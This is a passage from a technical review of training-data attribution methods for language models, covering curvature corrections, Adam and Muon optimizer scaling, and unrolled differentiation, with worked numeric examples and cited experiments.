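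DataInf's results do not fit this explanation. It was more accurate than the dot product in seven of the nine tests on Llama-2-7B and less accurate in seven of the nine on Mistral-7B, with differences of up to 27.5 points. If damping had made every version of the inverse nearly proportional to the identity, DataInf would have matched the dot product too. Li and colleagues report using the same damping for all the methods, but they also report using DataInf's recommended settings, so its damping may have differed.

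The differences may come from DataInf's approximation rather than from real curvature. DataInf inverts each training example's curvature separately and averages the results, whereas the influence function averages the curvatures first and then inverts. With one parameter, two examples whose curvatures are 0 and 2, and d = 0.1, the correct inverse is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, but DataInf averages 1/0.1 and 1/2.1 to get 5.24. Its results therefore show that changing the inverse can change the rankings in these models, but not that an accurate inverse would improve them.

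The high accuracy of representation similarity is weak evidence about curvature, because the tests measure whether two examples belong to the same group. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by gradients, and for arithmetic all methods did about equally well. This test comes closer to measuring an effect on training, although a method can do well on it just by selecting examples of the right class.

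Li and colleagues argue that influence functions have a deeper problem, because changes in parameters don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. But the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless examples and by 90.71 with the harmful ones. This is a weak objection because influence functions depend on the direction of the movement as well as its length, and the query's gradient distinguishes a movement that changes the answer from an equally long one that doesn't.

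### Agreement from a poor estimate of curvature

If a curvature-corrected score agrees with the dot product, the method may have failed to measure the curvature. Li and colleagues stopped LiSSA after ten updates. Each update adds one more term to the weight of every direction, so after ten updates a direction with eigenvalue λ has the weight

1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + … + (1 − λ)¹⁰.

Here λ includes the damping and the scaling that keeps the largest eigenvalue at or below 1. With enough updates, the weight would reach 1/λ.

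| Scaled eigenvalue λ | Weight after ten updates | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 11.0 | 100,000 |

All the flat directions get a weight of about 11, however their curvatures differ. So if nearly all the scaled eigenvalues are far below 0.1, ten updates produce about 11 times the dot product, even if the full inverse would give a very different result. Stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping, and it may explain some of the match that Li and colleagues found.

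It may also explain a result in the 2023 paper by Kwon and colleagues that introduced DataInf. According to Grünefeld and colleagues, the paper reported that iterative inversion gave the same results as the identity matrix on a model with 13 billion parameters. Unless the iterations had converged, that agreement is evidence about the solver, not about the curvature of large models.

In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) document a case where gradients with and without a curvature correction agreed because the curvature estimate was poor. They wanted influence scores over about 600 million parameters in models that process both images and text. One approximation they tried was the empirical Fisher matrix computed from 32 training examples. When they multiplied the query's gradient by the damped inverse of this matrix, the cosine between the result and the original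 gradient was 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees, so the correction left the direction almost unchanged.

A matrix built from 32 gradients has at most 32 non-zero eigenvalues, so the inverse is exactly I/d in every direction outside their span. If the correction had completely removed the part of the query's gradient inside that span, a cosine of 0.987 would mean that the span held only about 2.6% of the gradient's squared length. The examples' gradients were nearly orthogonal to one another, with an average cosine of −0.002, so doubling the number of examples captured only about 1.3 times as much of the query's gradient.

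The usual numerical checks did not reveal the problem. Yao and colleagues solved the equations with a relative error of about one in a million, and rankings from separate sets of curvature examples had a rank correlation of 0.993. The rankings were stable because damping determined nearly all of the inverse, whichever examples were used. A researcher who looked only at these checks and the cosine might have concluded that curvature doesn't matter in this model.

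Even a cosine of 0.987 between the original and corrected query gradients does not guarantee the same ranking. If the corrected gradient has length 1, its component at right angles to the original has length 0.16. This component can change the ranking because the training gradients' cosines with the query gradient may also be small. A document whose gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with the original query gradient and 0.1 with the added component would have a corrected score of 0.036. It would overtake a document with cosines of 0.03 and 0, whose corrected score would be 0.030.

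Yao and colleagues chose EK-FAC for their final scores because it isn't confined to the span of a few gradients. In small cases where they could compute the target curvature directly, the cosine between the EK-FAC result and the exact one was at least 0.997. Their comparison doesn't include the cosine between the EK-FAC result and the uncorrected gradient for the full model, so it doesn't show how much a better estimate changed the scores.

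They had also tried to invert the raw Hessian with an iterative solver. The largest influence score rose from 0.19 at 10 iterations to 3.31 at 160, and the top ten training examples at 10 iterations had none in common with the top ten at 160. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, which this solver can't handle, so the instability, like the cosine, is not evidence about whether curvature matters.

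### Agreement after retraining

Ten updates of LiSSA or a set of 32 gradients cannot explain all of the agreement, because some of it was found using EK-FAC. Grünefeld and colleagues cite *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, a 2025 workshop paper by Jaburi and colleagues, among the studies in which the identity matched or beat more elaborate corrections. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

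Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied the same question by retraining in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each selection. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the fifth that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the fifth that it ranked lowest raised the rate to almost 55%. The gradient cosine produced similar gaps on this dataset and two others, though EK-FAC did slightly better.

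This is better evidence than the LiSSA results that curvature adds little, because EK-FAC is a stronger approximation and the test measures an effect on the trained model. But Paulo and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the cosine rather than the dot product, so they had already removed the effect of gradient length. Each selection also contained 1,180 examples, so two methods could produce similar changes even if they ranked different examples highest.

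Their results also cast doubt on tests like Li and colleagues', which use group membership as the correct answer. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, identified the bad examples with an AUC of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EK-FAC had an AUC of 0.917, yet filtering with its scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard's.

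### Curvature estimated from the wrong data

Developers often don't release a model's training data, so outsiders who want a curvature matrix must compute it from other text. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this can be worse than using the identity. Their own problem is to estimate how much a prediction would vary across all the parameter values that fit the training data about equally well. To first order, this variance is

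g · Σg,

where g is the gradient of the predicted probability and Σ is the covariance of the plausible parameter values, which is roughly the inverse of the curvature. Replacing Σ with the identity gives the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖².

They compare the identity with a diagonal estimate of Σ from substitute data. Let sᵢ be the true variance of parameter i and ŝᵢ the estimated one. Both methods ignore interactions between parameters, which causes the same error in each. The remaining errors are

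- Σᵢ gᵢ²(sᵢ − ŝᵢ) for the substitute data
- Σᵢ gᵢ²(sᵢ − 1) for the identity.

Suppose the substitute text is all about sport. Parameters that matter only for science then seem to have no effect on the loss, so their estimated variances stay high and the model appears too uncertain about science. The factor gᵢ² makes this worse by giving the most weight to the parameters that the prediction depends on. Using the identity avoids this subject-specific error, but the formulas don't show that its total error is smaller, because that depends on how far the true variances are from equal.

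Grünefeld and colleagues tested this with DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned to sort internet discussion messages from the 20 Newsgroups dataset into 20 categories. They computed curvature from messages in one of four subject areas, from a representative sample of all four, and from the pooled data. Uncertainty estimates made with the identity matrix in place of curvature had a rank correlation of 0.979 with those made with the pooled curvature, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for estimates made with curvature from a single area.

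They also measured how unevenly each method over- or underestimated uncertainty across the four areas. The values below are ratios to the reference, scaled so that each row averages 1. The last column is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ratios divided by their mean.

| Source of curvature | Science | Computing | Recreation | Politics and religion | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
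| Representative sample | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Identity | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.21 |
| Science only | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.46 | 0.33 |
| Recreation only | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| Politics and religion only | 1.01 | 1.88 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Computing only | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.88 | 0.60 |

Each single-area estimate was lowest for its own area. Only three of the ten combinations of two or three areas had less variation than the identity. This is good evidence that curvature from an unrepresentative sample can mislead. But curvature from the representative sample gave the least variation of all, so it improved on the identity by this measure.

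This problem affects attribution less than it affects uncertainty estimation. An investigator who scores training documents must have those documents, and can estimate the curvature from a random sample of them. The objection still applies to someone who downloads a model with undisclosed training data and scores other texts that might resemble that data.

This premise is also in tension with the claim that damping makes curvature irrelevant. If damping determined nearly all of the inverse, the choice of data used to estimate the curvature would hardly affect the results. But in this experiment, estimating it from computing messages alone made the ratio for politics and religion almost seven times the ratio for computing. Curvature clearly had a large effect, at least in a model of this size.

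Grünefeld and colleagues expect the identity to become more accurate as models grow. On a small classification problem, they compared its estimates with a detailed simulation of the plausible parameter values. The correlation was high for the smallest networks, fell at intermediate sizes and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters. A second reference method let them extend the test to about 100 million parameters, with rank correlations above 0.96 throughout. But that method treats the parameters as independent, so it omits the same interactions as the identity. In a nonlinear regression problem, including curvature raised the rank correlation with the simulation from 0.81 to 0.97. They acknowledge that the trend may not continue to the size of current language models.

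### Squared lengths and products of two gradients

Even if the identity matrix gives accurate uncertainty estimates in very large models, it may not give accurate attribution scores. The uncertainty estimate is a squared length, which is a sum of terms that are never negative. If the correct weights on the directions all lie between 0.8 and 1, the weighted sum is between 80% and 100% of the unweighted one. A dot product of two different gradients can have positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so the same small errors in the weights can change its sign.

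For example, the gradient (5, 5) has a squared length of 50. Weighting the two directions by 1 and 0.8, or by 0.8 and 1, reduces it to 45. But if g_q = (5, 5) and g_z = (5, −4.8), the dot product is 25 − 24 = 1. Weights of 1 and 0.8 change it to 25 − 19.2 = 5.8, and weights of 0.8 and 1 change it to 20 − 24 = −4. Reducing one weight by 20% can therefore change the document's estimated influence from helpful to harmful.

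Rank correlation between squared lengths is also a lenient test. Gradients are probably much longer for unsure predictions than for confident ones, and any reasonable weighting preserves most of that order. On 20 Newsgroups, even the single-area estimates reached rank correlations of at least 0.920 while being badly wrong about whole subject areas. The identity's 0.979 is therefore weak evidence of accurate attribution, where a typical query has thousands of training documents with scores close to zero, and small errors in the weights can determine their order.

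## What is lost when the optimizer's state is ignored

The gradient dot product predicts the effect of one training step well, but only if the step follows the gradient. Developers almost always train language models with Adam, its variant AdamW or a newer optimizer such as Muon. These optimizers use running averages from earlier steps to change the gradient before they update the parameters. These averages make up the optimizer state, and leaving them out changes the score even when curvature is irrelevant.

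### How Adam turns a gradient into an update

Let g_t be the gradient of the average loss on the batch at step t. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, the first moment m and the second moment v:

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t².

Squares, roots and divisions apply to each parameter separately. Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for the low start, which gives m̂ and v̂. AdamW then makes the update

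θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) − ηλθ_t.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Dividing by √v̂ makes a parameter whose gradients are usually around 0.01 move about as far as one whose gradients are usually around 1.

The first moment, or momentum, spreads each gradient over many steps. With β₁ = 0.9, 10% of the gradient acts at its own step, 9% at the next, and a total of about 65% within the first ten steps.

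The last term in the update, weight decay, gradually erases earlier updates by shrinking every parameter slightly. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an update loses 0.003% of its effect per step, or about 26% over 10,000 steps.

Many developers also clip gradients, which means scaling down any batch gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang et al., 2026), which presents a method for choosing pretraining data during the run, uses a threshold of 1. If the batch gradient has length 4, every document in the batch contributes a quarter as much to the gradient that Adam receives. One document with a very long gradient can therefore reduce the contributions of all the others.

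The learning-rate schedule makes some steps larger than others, so the same document has more effect if the model trains on it while the rate is high. The learning rate is the same for every document at a single checkpoint, so it doesn't affect the ranking there, but it can change the ranking when a method adds up scores over a training run.

### The score for one Adam step

To first order, any small parameter change Δθ changes the loss on the query by g_q · Δθ. For Adam, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues simplify Δθ by holding the optimizer state fixed. They treat the earlier momentum as a constant and use the second moment from before the step, so that it doesn't depend on the document. A step on z is then

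Δθ ≈ −c D g_z + terms that do not depend on z,

where c = η(1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ᵗ), and D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√v̂ + ε). The terms that do not depend on z are the old momentum and the weight decay, which change the query's loss by the same amount whichever document the model trains on. Dropping them and the constant c leaves the score

g_q · D g_z.

Setting D to the identity gives the plain gradient dot product, which therefore estimates the effect of one stochastic gradient descent (SGD) step. If the model was trained with Adam, summing plain dot products over its checkpoints estimates each document's influence using SGD steps that never took place.

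The leave-one-out effect depends less directly on the optimizer. If the training loss had a single minimum and training always reached it, every optimizer would produce the same final model, and D would not belong in the formula. Language models don't meet these conditions, so their leave-one-out effects also depend on the optimizer, in a way that a one-step score does not capture.

### Dividing by the square root or by the whole second moment

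Suppose a model has two parameters and a second moment of v̂ = (1, 0.0001), so typical gradients are about 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1). Document A has gradient (0.5, 0), half the typical size for its parameter, and document B has gradient (0, 0.02), twice the typical size. Ignoring ε, the scores are:

| Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
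| Plain dot product | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Divided by √v̂, as in an Adam step | 0.5 | 2 |
| Divided by v̂ | 0.5 | 200 |

The plain dot product gives A a score 25 times B's, but an Adam step on B would lower the query's loss four times as much as one on A.

Dividing by v̂ is roughly a diagonal curvature correction. The diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix contains the average squared gradient of single examples, while v̂ contains the average squared gradient of whole batches. If the gradients in a batch of b examples mostly cancel, v̂ is about 1/b of the Fisher diagonal for every parameter, and this common factor doesn't affect the ranking. Adam divides by the square root of v̂ instead, so an Adam-scaled score is not an influence function with diagonal curvature.

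If we change the second parameter's units so that its stored value is ten times larger, B's plain score falls by a factor of 100 and its Adam-scaled score by a factor of 10, but the score divided by v̂ stays the same. The Adam-scaled score changes because an Adam step in the new units has a different effect on the model.

Published methods don't always distinguish between modeling the optimizer's step and correcting for curvature. TrackStar uses the second moments V stored by Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. It divides both the query's gradient and the training gradient by √V, so their dot product is divided by V. Chang and colleagues describe this correction as more faithful to the training process, but also as equivalent to the diagonal of a Gauss-Newton matrix. The second description fits the formula better, because predicting an Adafactor step would mean dividing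 by √V only once.

They tested the correction on their 8-billion-parameter model by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of facts. All scores in this comparison are cosines. The last column is the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the correct answer after one training step on a retrieved sentence.

| Correction | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise after one step |
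|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Second moments | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| Covariance of compressed gradients | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.295 | 0.87 |

Adding the second moments to the covariance correction changes little, as one would expect if both estimate curvature. None of these variants divides by √V only once, as the optimizer does, so the results don't show whether that scaling would better predict the effect of the training step.

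### Why Adam's update is not a sum of contributions

TracIn can divide the effect of a plain gradient step among the examples in the batch, but Adam's update doesn't divide this way because each example also changes the second moment.

The clearest case is Adam's first step. After bias correction, m̂ is the batch gradient g and v̂ is g², so the update is −ηg/(|g| + ε). Unless g is tiny, this is almost exactly −η times the sign of g, so the gradient's size has almost no effect on the update.

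Suppose the model has one parameter, the query's gradient is 1, and a batch contains four examples with gradients 5, 2, 1 and −2. Their average is 1.5, which is positive, so a sign-based update lowers the parameter by η and, to first order, lowers the query's loss by η too. If we remove any one example, the average of the other three is still positive and the update is unchanged. Each example's leave-one-out effect on this step is therefore zero, although the plain dot products are 5, 2, 1 and −2. On their own, three of the examples would lower the parameter by η and one would raise it by η, so adding up their separate steps gives a total fall of 2η, twice the actual one.

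The derivative leads to the same result. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, vary an example's weight in the batch gradient and follow the effect through both moments. At the first step, with ε ignored, a small extra amount of g_z changes g/√v̂ by

g_z/|g| − g · (2g g_z)/(2|g|³) = 0.

The first term comes from m̂ and the second from v̂. A score that holds v̂ fixed keeps only the first.

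Later in training, holding v̂ fixed is usually a good approximation, because with β₂ = 0.999 each batch's squared gradient has a weight of only 0.001 in the new second moment. Take a parameter with v = 0.0001 and a batch gradient of 0.02. With v held fixed, the predicted contribution to this step is 0.1 × 0.02/0.01 = 0.2 times the learning rate, and the true value is about 0.15% lower. But if the batch gradient is 1, the predicted contribution is 10 times the learning rate, while the true contribution is 3.0 times.

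Overestimates of influence may be most common for documents about rare subjects. The vector that represents a rare name receives no gradient from batches without that name, so its second moment, v, decays. After 10,000 such steps, v has fallen to about 0.005% of its earlier value. When the name appears again, a score that divides by the old √v can be enormous. In the actual update, the new gradient also raises v, which limits its contribution at that step to about 3.2 times the learning rate. When the old v is this small, the score is also sensitive to ε. Quirke and colleagues describe a related constant, inside Adam's square root, as a sensitive setting in their fine-tuning experiments.

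### How LESS builds Adam into the score

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used an Adam-based score to choose instruction-tuning data, which consists of requests paired with good answers. They had about 270,000 training examples and a handful of queries that represented the skill they wanted. LESS works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the data for four epochs (passes through this sample), and save a checkpoint and the optimizer state after each.
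2. At each checkpoint, compute the Adam update Γ that each training example would cause on its own, using the stored moments.
3. Compress the updates and the query gradients to 8,192 numbers each by random projection.
4. Add up the cosines between g_q and Γ over the checkpoints, weighted by the average learning rate in each epoch.
5. Train on the top 5% of the examples.

Using the average learning rate prevents an example from scoring higher just because it came early in an epoch, when the rate was higher. The cosine removes a preference for short answers. Xia and colleagues average the loss over an answer's tokens, and the resulting gradient tends to be smaller for longer answers, so a dot product would favour short ones. They found that this preference made the selected data markedly worse.

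Old momentum adds the same amount to every example's dot product with the query, but it can change how examples rank by cosine because it also changes the length of each update. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and two examples contribute (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4) to the update. Both have a cosine of 0.71 with the query. If the old momentum adds (1, 0) to each, the updates become (1.5, 0) and (1, 0.4), and the cosines are 0.71 and 0.92. The second example now ranks higher only because its contribution points in a different direction from the old momentum.

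Scoring data with the Adam update instead of the plain gradient improved accuracy only slightly. Xia and colleagues selected data for Llama-2-7B with three versions of the score after a warm-up on all the data. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 46.0 with random selection, 47.8 with the sign of the gradient, 49.7 with the plain gradient and 50.5 with the Adam update. On one of the benchmarks, the plain gradient did slightly better than Adam. The default version of LESS varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points on each benchmark, so the 0.8-point advantage is weak evidence for the Adam formula.

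Xia and colleagues also selected data using gradients from the original Llama-2-7B, without any warm-up. They used plain gradients because the pretraining optimizer state was not available. The selected data gave 46.2, hardly better than random. Plain gradients after the full warm-up gave 49.7, so most of the shortfall probably came from the missing warm-up and the use of a single checkpoint, rather than from the missing optimizer state.

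These results date from 2024 and come from older models, but the score is still in use. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses LESS to build a table of similarities between queries and candidates, and several selection algorithms then use the table to choose among the candidates.

### Recent tests with Adam and Muon

Deng and colleagues later measured the effect on attribution more directly. They removed one example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run and recorded the change in the query's loss. They compared these changes with two estimates that follow the effect of the removal through the later steps, one assuming SGD and the other using the actual AdamW updates. The table shows each estimate's rank correlation with the measured changes at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

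| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD assumed | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

This is the best evidence here that ignoring the optimizer makes influence estimates worse, because both estimates are of the same effect in the same run. In a small image classifier, assuming the wrong optimizer accounted for a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of training. Scores for a single step may therefore improve the most with the right scaling.

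*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* adds up contributions during training and holds the optimizer's state fixed to make them additive again. Values estimated by retraining with SGD and with Adam had a correlation of only 0.058, which suggests that an example's value depends on the optimizer, although noise in the estimates would also lower the figure. A separate correlation, between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, was about 0.11. In a test of how well the formulas predict actual changes in performance, the SGD version reached about 0.74 and the Adam version more than 0.99. The Adam version's result may partly reflect the fixed-state assumption in the paper's definition of a contribution.

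Muon requires a different correction. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, called momentum, and replaces it with a matrix whose singular values are all close to 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along its separate directions, so a direction with strength 10 and one with strength 0.1 produce updates of about the same size. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues calculate this transformation once per step from the stored momentum and apply it to every candidate document's gradient. For one weight matrix, the score becomes g_q · S g_z, where S is a full matrix that mixes parameters instead of scaling each separately. With either AdamW or Muon scaling, they choose half of the candidates at each step. They report an average gain of 2.2 percentage points over random selection across ten benchmarks, but this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes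 from the optimizer scaling.

In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) compared scores for five optimizers by pretraining models with 124 million and 720 million parameters. One of the five, Lion, updates each parameter by the sign of a mixture of momentum and gradient. If the momentum is 1 and the mixture is 90% momentum, the sign flips only for gradients below −9, so nearly all candidates get the same score, a problem Fan and colleagues call "sign collapse". They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the one-step gain from selection is proportional to the spread of the scores, so Lion's nearly uniform exact scores are of little use for choosing data.

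They also found that Adam-scaled scores selected the best data even when a version of Muon trained the model. This is evidence against always matching the score to the optimizer when choosing useful data, but it does not show that Adam-scaled scores predict Muon's updates better. Lion gives candidates nearly equal scores, which may be accurate, since replacing one candidate with another hardly changes its update.

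Adam's scaling also complicates storage. Random projection mixes the parameters, so the scaling has to be applied before it. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, applies the optimizer's rule to each example's gradient during training, before compression, because the exact update depends on the optimizer's state at that moment. If the state is held fixed at one checkpoint, one can instead scale only the query's gradient and keep an index of unscaled training gradients, since g_q · D g_z = (D g_q) · g_z.

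### When only the final weights are available

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights without the optimizer state, so an outsider can't calculate the exact effect of the developers' next training step. The outsider can often still estimate how training examples rank by influence.

The missing momentum doesn't matter for a dot product, because it adds the same amount to every document's score. The second moment does affect the comparison between documents, but an outsider can estimate it by running the model on many batches of text and averaging the squared batch gradients. Running Adam with a learning rate of zero does this, since it accumulates the averages without changing the weights. The text should resemble the training data, because an unrepresentative sample would distort the second moment just as it distorts an estimate of curvature. The estimate can't recover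 how the second moment changed during pretraining.

Using only the sign of each training gradient requires no optimizer state, but in the LESS experiments it selected worse data than using the plain gradient.

Another option is to fine-tune the model briefly and use the new optimizer state, as LESS does. The scores then describe the fine-tuned model and its optimizer, not the original pretraining run. This suits someone who plans to fine-tune the model anyway, because that training would not use the developers' old state. A new Adam optimizer starts with both moments at zero, so its first update is close to the sign of the batch gradient, and a score based on the pretraining state would be wrong for that step. Quirke and colleagues similarly note that methods that need intermediate checkpoints work only on the user's own fine-tuning for models such as Llama and Qwen, which have only final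 checkpoints available.

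## Historical influence and why a score at one checkpoint does not measure it

Scaling a gradient by the optimizer's state makes a score more accurate for a single training step. But a language model usually trains for thousands of steps after it uses a document, and those steps can erase, preserve or magnify the document's effect. A score from one checkpoint does not account for these later steps.

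### Credit for past steps and the run without the document

Historical influence can mean two things. One is document z's credit in the actual training run, which is the sum of its shares of the drop in loss on q at the steps that used z. TracIn estimates this credit.

The other is a counterfactual. Repeat the run with the same starting parameters, data order and other random choices, but leave z out. If training takes T steps, the counterfactual influence of z is

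L(q, θ_T without z) − L(q, θ_T),

which is positive if z helped. Leaving z out means dropping its gradient from each batch that contained it. The update still divides by the original batch size, so the other documents keep their weights. The leave-one-out effect is different, because it averages over new runs with new random choices.

The two versions can give different results even in a model with one parameter. Suppose the parameter starts at θ = 0, and the loss is ½(θ − 1)² on the query and on each of two identical documents. With a learning rate of 0.5, a step on the first copy moves θ to 0.5 and lowers the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.125. A step on the second copy moves θ to 0.75 and lowers the loss to 0.031. If we leave out either copy, the model takes only one step and ends with a loss of 0.125.

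| | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in the actual run | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| Counterfactual influence | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.188 |

The first copy gets four times as much credit as the second because the loss was higher when the model trained on it. Yet removing either copy changes the final model by exactly the same amount. The credits add up to the total fall in the loss, but the effects of removing each copy separately add up to less, because the remaining copy partly makes up for the missing one.

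### Carrying each step forward to the end of training

Calculus gives an estimate of the counterfactual without repeating the run. Suppose the model trains by stochastic gradient descent on batches of b examples. Multiply the loss on z by 1 + ε wherever z appears, so that ε = 0 gives the actual run and ε = −1 removes z. If n_t is the number of times z appears in the batch at step t, the update becomes

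θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η_t/b) [sum of the batch's gradients + ε n_t g_z(θ_t)].

Let r_t be the derivative of θ_t with respect to ε, at ε = 0. Differentiating the update gives

r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t − (η_t/b) n_t g_z(θ_t),

where H_t is the Hessian of the average loss on that batch. The last term is the direct effect of using z at step t. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier uses, which the new step changes because the batch's gradients now come from a slightly different point.

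Since r_0 = 0, applying this rule T times leaves one term for each use of z. Taking the dot product with the query's final gradient, and reversing the sign so that a positive score means that z helps, gives

score = Σ_t (η_t/b) n_t g_q(θ_T) · P_t g_z(θ_t),

where P_t = (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1} H_{t+1}).

This method is called unrolled differentiation. P_t has one factor for every step after step t. Along a direction with curvature λ, each factor multiplies the effect of z by 1 − ηλ. Moderate positive curvature shrinks the effect, zero curvature leaves it unchanged and negative curvature makes it grow.

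In the example with two copies, the first copy's gradient was −1 when the model trained on it, and the second copy's was −0.5. The later step on the second copy multiplies the first copy's effect by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so both copies get a score of 0.0625. The scores are correctly equal but smaller than the true effect of 0.094, because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change in a document's weight, and removing the document is a large change.

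Compared with this formula, the gradient dot product at the final checkpoint leaves out four things:

- the gradient of z at the time the model used it
- the learning rate at that time
- the position of z in the run and the number of times the model used it
- the factors in P_t, which represent the effect of later training.

Two identical documents always get the same score at one checkpoint, even if training used one at the first step and the other at the last.

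TracIn, which adds up dot products over the run, restores the first three, at least approximately, but still leaves out P_t. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, point out that TracIn is a sum over steps, so reordering the terms would not change the score. If a change affects only one step, the sum has only one term, even though every later step would start from different parameters. Leaving out this later effect is a flaw if TracIn is meant to predict the run without z, but not if it is meant to assign credit.

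TracIn's first-order estimates for the two copies are 0.5 and 0.125, the same four-to-one ratio as their credit. Hydra uses the query's final gradient, as unrolling does, but treats every Hessian as zero, so P_t becomes the identity. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues compared both methods with their own, SOURCE, which approximates P_t. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the linear datamodeling scores (LDS) with one trained model were 0.20 for TracIn, 0.16 for Hydra and 0.46 for SOURCE. Hydra had access to every step of the run, so a full record of the gradients was not enough to predict the effect of removing data accurately.

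### From the dot product to the influence function

The model used earlier to show how curvature can reverse a ranking also shows how the correct ranking depends on the length of training. The curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, the query's gradient is (1, 1), document A's gradient is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). Assume that these gradients stay constant, that the learning rate is 0.01 and that the document has a little extra weight at every step. The effect per unit of extra weight after T steps is the dot product of g_q with

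Σ_j η (I − ηH)^j g_z = H⁻¹ (I − (I − ηH)^T) g_z,

where j runs from 0 to T − 1. Document A's factor is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, so each step completely erases the effect of the previous ones. Document B's factor is 0.99, so its effect accumulates.

| Training steps | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.634 |
| Convergence | 0.020 | 1.000 |

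After one step, document A's effect is twice document B's, as the gradient dot product predicts. B's effect overtakes A's at the third step, and at convergence it is 50 times as large, as the influence function predicts. Neither formula gives the right ratio of the two effects after 100 steps.

The closed form also suggests how much damping to use. In a direction with curvature λ, it weights the gradients by (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/λ, which is close to ηT when λ is small and close to 1/λ when λ is large. The damped weight 1/(λ + d) has the same limits if d = 1/(ηT), so a large d corresponds to a short run. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, d is 1, and the damped scores are 0.0198 for A and 0.5 for B, though the score for B only roughly matches the closed form.

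Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that unrolling converges to the influence function in more general models, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. The proof requires, among other conditions, a suitably decaying learning rate, convergence to a local minimum and a training gradient with no component in directions where the loss is flat. With such a component, the effect of z would grow at every step and never converge. They expect the derivative to diverge if the run ends at a saddle point. On a small regression task, the correlation between predictions from unrolling and from influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training. Because language-model pretraining normally stops well before convergence, the theorem supports influence functions more strongly for small models than for large ones.

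The table also assumes that the model uses the document at every step, but in pretraining a model may see a document only once. Suppose a run of 100 steps uses A or B at a single step, with full weight, and the other steps have the same curvature as before. A lowers the query's loss by 0.02 if it is used at the last step. If A is used any earlier, the next step erases its effect. B lowers the loss by 0.01 if it comes last and by 0.0037 if it comes first. Averaged over all positions, the effects are 0.0002 for A and 0.0063 for B, which are the table's 100-step values divided by 100. The closed form therefore gives the right ranking on average over orderings of the data, but the ranking in a single run can be the opposite.

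### SOURCE: unrolling in a few segments

Exact unrolling needs the parameters and batch at every step. SOURCE, the approximation by Bae, Lin and colleagues, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, curvature and learning rate as constant within each. The calculation has five steps:

1. Save several checkpoints and group them into segments. Most of their experiments used six checkpoints and three segments, covering early, middle and late training.
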